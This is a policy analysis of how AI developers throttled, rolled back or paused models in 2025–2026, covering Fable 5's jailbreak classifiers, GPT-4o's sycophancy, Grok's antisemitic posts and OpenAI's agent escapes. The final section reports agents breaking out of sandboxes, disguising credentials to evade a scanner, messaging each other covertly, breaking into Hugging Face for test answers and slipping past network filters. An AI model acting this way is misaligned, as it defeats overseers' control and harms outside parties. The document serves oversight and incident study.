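The throttle that Anthropic introduced on 1 July restricts requests rather than users. Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour that Amazon had reported. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice, as with Fable 5's security blocks since launch, and Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 returned worldwide, not only in the US (Android Authority, *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*, 2026).

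Passing blocked requests to a fallback model reduces the harm from false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flags 10% of legitimate requests and the system refuses them, users lose 10% of the service's value. If Opus 4.8 answers those requests instead, and its answers are worth 80% as much as Fable 5's, users lose only 2% (again, the figures are invented). An operator can then set a stricter limit without driving people away. The notice also helps users, because a programmer who knows that a weaker model wrote the answer can check it more carefully or reword the request.

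The fallback has to be safe for the requests it receives, though. Anthropic's tests found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified for Amazon's researchers. If that information was dangerous, sending the request to Opus 4.8 may deliver it anyway, unless the older model's safeguards block it. If it was not dangerous, as Anthropic believes, the block protects nobody directly and serves only as a buffer around more serious requests. The fallback makes good sense for requests that need abilities only Fable 5 has, because Opus 4.8 cannot fulfill them.

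Customers could also have used a fallback during the shutdown, because Anthropic kept its other models running. Software that switched automatically to Opus 4.8 would have lost some quality on 12 June, while software that relied on Fable 5 alone would have broken. In *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026), the founder of one firm advises businesses to include a second model in their contracts. A second model from the same company would have been enough this time, but it would not help if a government restricted the whole company.

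### How the safety margin works

Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that it believes are probably harmless. It calls this band of requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Its classifiers are meant to separate four kinds of request:

| Kind of request | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
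| High-risk dual use | Testing defences by attacking them; writing code that exploits a flaw | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other widely available tools can also find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a margin |
| Benign | Debugging; fixing known flaws; studying past attacks | Allow, with some false alarms |

A simplified example shows why the margin helps against jailbreaks. In this example, the classifier gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100, truly harmful requests score about 90, and a jailbreak lowers any score by 20 points. A jailbreak therefore lowers a harmful request's score to about 70. The request gets through if the classifier blocks only scores above 80, but stays blocked if it blocks everything above 50. With the lower threshold, the jailbreak can still get an answer to a fairly innocent request by lowering its score from 60 to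 40, but that answer does little harm. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak and puts Amazon's finding in that class.

A stronger technique would get past the margin. If it lowered scores by 60 points for one kind of attack, it would be a narrow harmful jailbreak, and if it did so for a wide range of attacks, it would be a universal jailbreak, which no tolerable margin would stop. According to Anthropic, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the time of the relaunch, although outside testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours looking before the release.

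The margin inconveniences users every day, whether or not anyone attacks. Many had complained before the shutdown that the safeguards were too broad, and the new classifier made this worse. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post in which Anthropic promised to reduce the false alarms over the following weeks. Anthropic has not published how many there are, so outsiders can't judge whether the added safety justifies them. A wide margin is still the right starting point for a model that might help somebody attack a hospital or a power grid, given the harm that could follow from missing such a request.

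### Why 99% on one technique is not 99% coverage

The 99% figure applies to one technique that Anthropic already knew about and had trained the classifier to catch. Total coverage also depends on how well the safeguards stop everything else that attackers try. In a made-up example where this technique accounts for 5% of harmful attempts, and the safeguards stop 99% of those but only 60% of the others, they stop about 62% of all attempts. Blocking every attempt that uses the known technique would raise that total by only 0.05 percentage points.

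The figure is even less informative because attackers drop a technique that no longer works and try others. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that some of these will succeed because a classifier learns an approximate boundary from examples, and no amount of data makes it perfect. It adds that developers can still make attacks much harder, so an imperfect boundary is worth having.

A 1% failure rate also offers little protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeded independently with a 1% chance, 69 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success, and a program could make those in minutes. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and a long run of blocked requests from one account is easy to notice. These other safeguards may do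 more against persistent attackers than lowering the classifier's failure rate further would.

McCann credits the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, with confirming the 99% figure. Anthropic's post says only that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agree that both are extraordinarily strong. This assessment is more relevant to coverage than the 99% figure, but it doesn't include a rate. A useful test would have outside experts invent techniques that the classifier's designers have never seen, and count how often those experts obtain help that weaker models can't give. Anthropic has since invited researchers to submit jailbreaks through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws. Those reports will reveal new techniques but won't measure how often the safeguards hold.

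### Was the shutdown proportionate?

The dispute is mostly about how much Fable 5 added to what attackers could already do. Anthropic repeated the tasks in Amazon's report with other models, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. All eight models Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If those results are right, disabling Fable 5 prevented almost none of this particular harm, because an attacker could use another model.

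Officials described the finding very differently. One told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had led to the controls. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the Fox Business article, also reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Another official told Axios that rival models did not pose the same threat, because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government makes its own assessments and pointed to CAISI, but the Commerce Department has not published an assessment for this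 case.

The government also blamed Anthropic's attitude. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a Politico interview in which a senior White House official said the controls were "a last resort" after hours of asking the company to cooperate. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that fixing the problem or pausing access would have avoided the order. Anthropic's side denies refusing a fix and says the first call contained no details. These accounts come mostly from anonymous people with an interest in the outcome, so they are weak evidence about who was unreasonable that day.

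Amazon has said less than either. Its spokesperson said publicly only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. Sources familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy had stressed his concern about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's. If so, Amazon's warning was a weaker reason to single out Anthropic than it first appeared. Amazon later helped Anthropic and the government review the evidence.

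The most detailed independent assessment comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who sits on one of the Commerce Department's advisory committees. Anthropic showed her the research report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used the model for ordinary defensive work, and that turning its output into test scripts took several manual steps. She argues that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software. The false alarms on routine coding after the relaunch partly support her argument. Moussouris says Anthropic is not paying her, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes, though the company chose whom to show the report to. More than 80 other security executives and experts signed an open letter against the controls, but Moussouris acknowledges that they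 had not read the report.

On this evidence, the jailbreak did not justify a shutdown. Anthropic ran the comparison with weaker models itself, but Moussouris reached a similar view independently, and anyone with the report could repeat the tests. CAISI's reported praise for the old safeguards also supports this conclusion. The government's best argument is that one narrow bypass, three days after launch, suggested that others existed, which matters because Fable 5 contains the full abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards. Demanding immediate action was reasonable if officials had secret evidence of a serious bypass, but they have never shown any, and 18 days later they let the same model return with one extra classifier. Lutnick referred to the "diversion risks now presented" without explaining what had changed.

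Anthropic could have taken a much smaller step on 12 June. It already had classifiers that could recognise security topics, and it could have widened their margin until every request about computer security went to the fallback model, Opus 4.8, then narrowed it again as testing progressed. That would have removed the public version's security abilities for everyone, foreign or American, while leaving them free to use Fable 5 for translation or tax questions. Neither side appears to have described such an offer. Officials might have refused it, but a US official told the Financial Times that patching the jailbreak could end the stand-off, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). That suggests officials cared more about what the model would do than about who was using it.

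The government probably restricted users because export law let it do so quickly. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce regularly sends companies private letters imposing licence requirements, usually for particular customers, but calls this one unprecedented in breadth. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it. Several export control experts doubt that the law covers a model people use remotely, since Anthropic never sends them a copy. A government that could order a specific safeguard, with a deadline and a published reason, would have had less cause to ban users by nationality.

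### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

After the shutdown, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so that companies and governments could agree on when to act. It has four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak significantly speeds up experts |
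| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is public and easy to find |

In a later draft, Anthropic adds up the four scores to place a jailbreak on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. Reviewers can raise the result, for instance if a narrow technique has uncovered one devastating flaw in widely used software, but cannot lower it.

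By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding involved no capability gain, so it would be rated CJS-0. If the bypass opened all of Mythos's abilities, as the officials' account implies, it would score near the top for both gain and breadth. Using the scale would have focused everyone on how much capability the bypass added, which a few days of testing could have shown, though the scale alone would not have settled the disagreement.

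Capability gain shrinks as other tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find it before then would have been severe, but today every scanner detects it, so the gain is zero. An operator should therefore keep reviewing its restrictions and drop those that now block only what everyone can do. The danger is that each developer can use another's leaks to excuse its own. If one company releases a powerful model with poor safeguards, the same leak in every other model counts as merely informational, even though the world has become less safe.

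Developers have a conflict of interest when they score the severity of jailbreaks in their own models. Anthropic, for example, had an obvious interest in a low score for Amazon's jailbreak. Gleave, who has tested models for several developers, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that they listen to outside findings but dispute the severity and set their own timetable for fixes. CNAS proposes that the government collect reports of new jailbreaks, assess their severity and match the response to it. This would reduce the conflict of interest if the government published enough of its reasoning for others to check.

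The draft scale also omits the step that mattered most in June, which is deciding what level of severity justifies a filter, a smaller group of users or a shutdown. Anthropic does promise to begin preliminary mitigations immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe class. Developers and governments could agree on the missing thresholds now, while neither side knows whose model the next incident will involve.

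### Limits that users could not see

Anthropic had already faced another dispute over Fable 5 before the export order. In the 319-page system card, the safety document released with the model, it disclosed that Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker help with advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Requests about cybersecurity or biology visibly switched users to a less powerful model, but for AI development, Fable 5 kept answering with no sign that its help was limited, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

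Anthropic estimated that the hidden restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers protested within hours, including some who usually side with the company on safety. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it appalling to lose access to a leading model "in an under the table fashion". The day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. The restriction had been in place since launch, so it was not a throttle as this report uses the term, but an operator imposing a throttle must also choose whether to make it visible to users.

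Hiding a limit does more damage than the small percentage of affected requests suggests. Someone who gets a poor answer about training a model cannot tell whether the question was hard, the model was weak or the operator had interfered. That doubt extends to the other 99.97% of requests, since nobody knows exactly which ones the limit covers. An open refusal would take up a few seconds of a researcher's time, but a hidden limit might lead them to publish a false conclusion about what the model can do, or to spend days repairing code that the operator had set the model to make worse.

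Hiding a restriction also makes its errors harder for the operator to find. Users can report a false positive only if they notice it, so a hidden restriction draws few complaints even when it affects many legitimate requests. Google's silent block on gorilla pictures had a similar effect, although an empty search result did not look like a genuine answer. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the new, visible safeguards, and their complaints can help it find the errors.

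A serious argument for secrecy is that every visible block helps an attacker work out what is restricted. Someone who sees a notice knows at once to try different words, whereas someone who gets a subtly useless answer may waste a week on it. This might justify concealing how a classifier reaches its decisions, but not passing off a weakened answer as the model's best work, because the operator will make mistakes that harm honest users. The visible notice that Fable 5 has had for cybersecurity requests since its launch is a better compromise, because it tells users that a weaker model has taken over without requiring Anthropic to reveal which words triggered the change.

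## GPT-4o, Grok and faults that no restriction isolates

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad decisions. In July 2025, xAI's Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public replies on X. No particular kind of request, answer or user was responsible for the harm in either case. OpenAI returned to the earlier version within days. xAI stopped Grok's public replies while it looked for the cause.

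### How training for approval went wrong

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. It made ChatGPT sycophantic, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT praised almost any idea and supported delusions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

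OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

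Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a bad one. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings give them 4 and 9. If ratings make up 20% of the total score, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 5.8. If a second change raises their share to 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 6.6 to 6.4, and training starts to push the model towards flattery.

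OpenAI's checks before the launch missed this. Its offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions without real users, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

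A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. OpenAI judges such tests by users' ratings, their preferences between two answers and how much they use the product, and it had just trained the model to win better ratings. More participants would only have shown more precisely that people enjoyed being agreed with. OpenAI needed a measure that did not depend on pleasing users, such as how often the model endorsed bad plans in a test set.

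OpenAI has since promised to test models for sycophancy before launch and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even if the A/B results are good. It also plans to let volunteers try some updates early. These trials will help only if OpenAI asks the volunteers about more than whether they liked the new version.

### Why a filter on flattery would have failed

In all the harmful answers, ChatGPT agreed with the user more than it should have. Software can detect this only by assessing how much agreement the user's idea deserved, because the same words, such as "Yes, you should resign", may be good advice for one person and terrible advice for another.

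OpenAI could not have found the harm by looking at what users asked, either. People asked ChatGPT for its opinion on poems, business plans, family quarrels and medical worries, and blocking all these requests would have removed much of the service. It would also have missed some of the harm, because the update made ChatGPT fuel anger and reinforce negative emotions, which can happen when nobody has asked for an opinion.

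Restricting users would have been no easier. In its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and acknowledged that a single default personality could not suit them all. Sycophancy was more dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis than for someone who wanted feedback on a poem, but OpenAI had no reliable way to tell which users were in crisis.

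OpenAI could have built a filter that removed lavish praise. Suppose it caught 40% of the harmful answers and wrongly blocked 20% of legitimate use (both figures are invented). With the earlier values of *L* = 100 for daily harm and *V* = 40 for the daily value of legitimate use, the total loss would be 68 a day, compared with 40 for disabling ChatGPT.

The filter would also have hidden the fault, because complaints would have fallen much faster than the harm. The absurd compliments made many users complain, and by Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong. Without the compliments, ChatGPT could still have encouraged a reckless plan, and its sober tone might have made the advice more convincing.

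### From a new instruction to a full rollback

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. It has not said how well the change worked. New instructions often have only a partial effect on a model, because its training still shapes its answers. In New York Times tests described by The Decoder, xAI's repeated changes to Grok's instructions had moved its answers to the political right on more than half of the questions by 11 July 2025, but Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion.

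On Monday, OpenAI began replacing the update with the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The first users to receive the update therefore had it for about five days.

A rollback has different costs from a throttle. It leaves whatever harm the earlier version also does, and it removes the improvements that came with the update. If the earlier version does a share *r* of the current harm, and users lose a share *u* of the value, the daily loss is

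*rL* + *uV*

With invented values of *r* = 0.1 and *u* = 0.05, and *L* and *V* as before, this comes to 12. The figure for a rollback can be this low because users keep nearly everything and the operator does not have to recognise harmful answers one at a time.

### Stopping Grok's public replies

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". By Tuesday 8 July, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). It commented on a user's Jewish surname with "Every damn time, as they say", and named Hitler as the historical figure best suited to deal with the supposed problem. Users also got it to write violent rape narratives.

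That afternoon, Grok appeared to stop answering in text on X and produced only images, and later it stopped producing those too, NPR observed. People could still talk to it in a private tab, according to Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*. xAI switched the public account back on early on Saturday 12 July.

xAI also announced a narrower measure on the Tuesday evening. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes its statement that it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". On its own, such a filter would have been a gamble. "Every damn time" contains no slur, and only the surname in the thread makes it antisemitic. A rape narrative about a named person may not count as hate speech at all. Blocking replies in hostile threads would have left gaps as well, because some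 of the Nazi references appeared without any prompting, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

Blocking all public text, by contrast, didn't require xAI to judge what each reply meant. Stopping the images as well made sense, since a picture can carry a slogan. xAI restricted the public replies, where the harm was worst, much as Apple did with news summaries. Users lost little because they could still ask Grok most of the same questions in private.

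A broad throttle like this can limit the harm while engineers look for the cause. Suppose that Grok's public replies did all of the harm and provided half of its value. With *L* = 100 and *V* = 40 again, stopping the replies loses 20 a day in value. A hate-speech filter that wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate use loses 2 a day plus the harm it misses, so it is better only if it prevents more than 82% of the harm. To show that with 95% confidence, xAI would have had to test the filter on at least 16 randomly chosen harmful posts and have it catch them all, and it had little time to collect them. With the replies stopped, xAI could test a filter without exposing anyone to its mistakes.

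The main criticism of the stop is that it came late. According to xAI's account in Engadget, the faulty update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and was active for 16 hours, which puts the stop at about 3 p.m. the next day. xAI says it noticed the bad replies that morning, so it took at least three hours to act, compared with the 60 minutes in Microsoft's guidance. Some of the posts were still visible after Grok stopped posting, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames "user prompts" for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts*.

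xAI has since written holding measures of this kind into its policy. In its risk management framework of August 2025, xAI (2025) says that it may temporarily shut a system down completely until it has developed "a more targeted response", if leaving it running would unjustifiably raise the likelihood of a catastrophic event. Grok's antisemitic posts would hardly have met that condition. xAI (2026) replaced "a catastrophic event" with "a risk" in its framework of 30 June 2026, which makes the clause relevant to ordinary incidents. But the company still says only that it "may" do this, and neither document sets a deadline.

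### Old instructions added upstream of the model

xAI attributed the July posts to code that prepared the input for Grok's public account. An update to that code added a set of old instructions, which xAI had meant to retire, to what the model received. By this account, the fault was not in the model itself.

xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time, to find out which instructions mattered. Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines that xAI blamed. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's tone and context and reflect them in its reply, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. In a thread full of extremist posts, Grok therefore matched their extremist tone. The instruction to reflect a post's tone applied to any subject, so banning particular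 topics would not have removed the cause.

NPR instead reported that Grok's behaviour appeared to stem from the weekend instruction about politically incorrect claims, which xAI removed on the Tuesday. Fortune (2025) reported that users had already noticed a shift to the right by that morning. The timing of the worst posts fits the later change better, but the weekend instruction could have made them more likely. xAI could have tested Grok with each change separately and then with both. It has published its conclusions but no figures for how often such posts appeared, so outsiders can't check how much each change contributed.

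Musk blamed users, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". This is consistent with xAI's finding that Grok copied the tone of a thread, but it doesn't explain the posts that nobody prompted.

### When a rollback is the right response

A rollback is likely to work if the operator changed something recently, has an earlier version known to be free of the fault, and can see that the harm began when the change reached users. xAI met all three conditions in May 2025, when Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The Decoder (2025) reported that somebody had altered the system prompt without authorisation in the early hours of 14 May, and that xAI restored the previous version.

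| Incident | Recent change | Earlier version without the fault | Onset matches the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | Edit to the system prompt | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Update to the model | Yes, for the worst of it | Yes |
| Grok, July 2025 | Two sets of instructions | Probably, if xAI removed both | Yes, for the later set |
| Waymo, autumn 2025 | Software release | Unclear | Only partly, since the first violation came before most cars had the release |
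| Bing Chat, February 2023 | The launch itself | None in public use | Yes |

A gradual release gives the operator a good test of the third condition. While half of the users have the update, complaints should come equally from both groups if the update is harmless. In that case, the chance that the first ten complaints all come from users with the update is about one in 1,000. The operator should compare the two groups' complaints before completing the release, and stop the release if they differ.

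The operator also has to know everything that changed. An engineer who checked only Grok's model and its published instructions would have missed the 7 July update, because it was in the code that assembled the input. Operators should keep one dated record of changes to the model, the instructions and the surrounding software. If several changes were made close together, the operator can undo them all to contain the harm, then test each one separately. Undoing only the latest change is faster but may leave part of the cause in place.

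An operator has to understand a fault to repair it, but not to roll back to an earlier version. OpenAI started rolling back GPT-4o on the Monday and was still investigating the causes later that week.

### Limits of going back

Sometimes every available version has the fault. Maginative reports that on 12 July Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to correct Grok through its system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The foundation model is the large model that a company trains first and then adapts into a product. If the garbage came from its training data, going back to an earlier system prompt would have made bad replies less frequent without removing their source. The operator then has to keep restricting the system until it has trained a better model, or withdraw the system if no restriction is good enough.

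GPT-4o may have had a milder form of this problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy "for a while" before April, so the older version it restored was probably not free of it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it could not have known exactly how much better the older version was, but it did know that people had used that version daily without a similar outcry. Once the new test existed, OpenAI could have run it on both versions and published the difference.

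A company may measure a fault without acting on it. xAI cites the GPT-4o incident in its 2025 framework and measures sycophancy in its own models, but the only release limit it sets for such tendencies concerns lying. Under that limit, xAI may release a model if it is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures models to lie.

Rolling back a bad change also leaves its cause in place. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that after the May incident, xAI said someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, and the company promised further checks. Less than two months later, retired instructions reached the public account through a software update, so the new checks either did not cover that code or failed.

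A rollback also cannot undo what a system has already published. xAI's next model, Grok 4, also called itself "MechaHitler" when users asked for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web and found a viral meme about the July posts, according to xAI's explanation of 15 July, which Willison quotes. The company changed the instructions, among other things telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of its predecessors. Deleting the original posts sooner might have helped a little, but screenshots and news reports would have remained.

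Harms that develop slowly may not appear around the time of any change to the system. A user who comes to depend on an agreeable chatbot over several months could be harmed by a version that seemed fine in its first week. By then the operator may have released several more updates, and returning to the version before the fault would also remove every security fix made since. In its first statement, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

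Some users will also want the withdrawn version back. People in OpenAI's A/B test had liked the sycophantic model, and after Grok returned, some users complained about the fix and called for "MechaHitler" again, according to Engadget. Those users were trolls, but the reaction of Replika's users showed that losing a familiar companion can cause real distress. OpenAI limited this problem by rolling back its update in less than a week, when few people can have become attached to it.

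OpenAI also said it would let users choose among several default personalities. That would help people who prefer a warmer tone, but those most at risk from a model that always agrees with them may be the most eager to choose one. OpenAI should therefore let users choose how warmly ChatGPT speaks, but require every personality to pass the same test for endorsing bad decisions.

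## OpenAI's successive restrictions on its own agents

Between early summer and October 2026, OpenAI repeatedly restricted its most advanced models, known as frontier models, because agents running on them had got past their limits during research. The restrictions applied to OpenAI's own staff, evaluations and training runs, so the main drawback was delayed research. The first restriction covered a single model, but by October OpenAI had cut off live internet access for all frontier model training.

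| 2026 | What OpenAI restricted | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| Early summer | Internal use of one long-running model | Training and evaluation of other models |
| 5–8 July | A known route out of the test environment | Other routes through the same service |
| From about 20 July | Frontier models in research that could run code or reach the internet | Work that OpenAI approved case by case |
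| By 18 August | One stage of training for two weeks, and the largest planned run for longer | Smaller runs; some network connections |
| Late September | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Less capable models |
| From 1 October | The live internet, for frontier training | A stored copy of the web; released products |

### A model that kept trying

In May, OpenAI announced that an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods had disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reports that during limited internal use the model ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that restricts what a program can reach. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they met such a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it.

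In one test, the model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible and post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The test came from a public contest whose instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public website for code, and the model followed those instructions instead. The sandbox blocked the post, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted the results. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries used it. In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using a login credential, and the model disguised the credential so the scanner no longer recognised it. A filter that checked one action at a time could classify each step as harmless.

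OpenAI paused access to the model. The company turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. This monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity.

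That test was fairly weak because it used the incidents that had shaped the safeguards, which tends to overstate coverage. The severity ratings are also questionable. In one of the misses, the model issued a command to end every process it had permission to end, which did no damage only because it timed out. Still, OpenAI restored access only for limited internal use and under monitoring, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks. The restriction seems to have worked for that model and that use.

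### The break-in at Hugging Face

On the day OpenAI published that account, its investigators connected another group of its agents to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These agents were taking part in cybersecurity evaluations, which the new monitor did not cover.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack to May. Many of OpenAI's training environments had no internet access and no way for agents to communicate. But the sandboxes shared an internal service that supplied software packages and had limited internet access. Agents found weaknesses in this service and used it to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

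On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents took the service down. OpenAI's security team blocked a known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. Rebuilding it also erased the messages. The evaluations then resumed. OpenAI's timeline lists both the rebuilt service and the agents' renewed internet access under 8 July, so the repair kept them offline only briefly.

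The team had designed its restriction to address only the part of the problem it knew about. Another internal team had noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the outage did not know how significant these were. If they had known, they would have had good reason to keep the evaluations stopped.

On 11 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to their test, and took a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI began stopping the evaluations that day and later quarantined the model mainly responsible.

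After the attack, OpenAI found that the 198 tasks no model had ever solved, out of 898 in the test, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible. Removing the unsolved tasks would have shortened the test by 22% and might have prevented much of the trouble. But OpenAI drew this explanation from the incident itself, and the next escape came during a different kind of task.

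The lack of monitoring mattered more. OpenAI already had software reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, in many training runs, but not in the evaluations involved. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, since the company had improved its monitoring with hindsight from the incident.

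### The wider pauses of July and August

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped restricting one route at a time. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then decided which kinds of work could safely resume. Pausing first and then reopening selectively would also have suited Grok's image tool, where xAI closed some routes and left others open.

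The same post, dated 18 August, announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. One reason was Hugging Face, and another was preliminary evidence that Astra, OpenAI's next model, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability under the company's own safety framework. Smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Experts told Fortune that the computing power for the investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

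OpenAI used the time to strengthen its sandboxes and extend its monitoring. It now required monitoring for any use of Astra with tools, and for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expected staff to pause the run unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

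OpenAI also cut the number of connections through which a model might reach the internet, but kept some for measurement, logging and checking identities, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

### The escape on 20 September

In September, a research model got out of an environment that OpenAI had again intended to be offline. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, which draws on OpenAI's incident report, gives the date as 20 September, as does InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), which covers the restart. NDTV's syndicated article about the restart gives 2 September, probably because of a dropped zero.

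The agent had to identify a person from biographical clues and a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. When its searches returned nothing relevant, it tried other search engines but could not reach them. It then inferred that the task might come from a public set of test questions, found those questions in the stored copy, and searched them for the answer without success. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* describes how the agent next tested its network access. One filter blocked its direct request to a public chatbot, but a gap in another filter let the agent reach the chatbot indirectly. It asked the chatbot a simple question about France, then sent 18 requests for help with the task.

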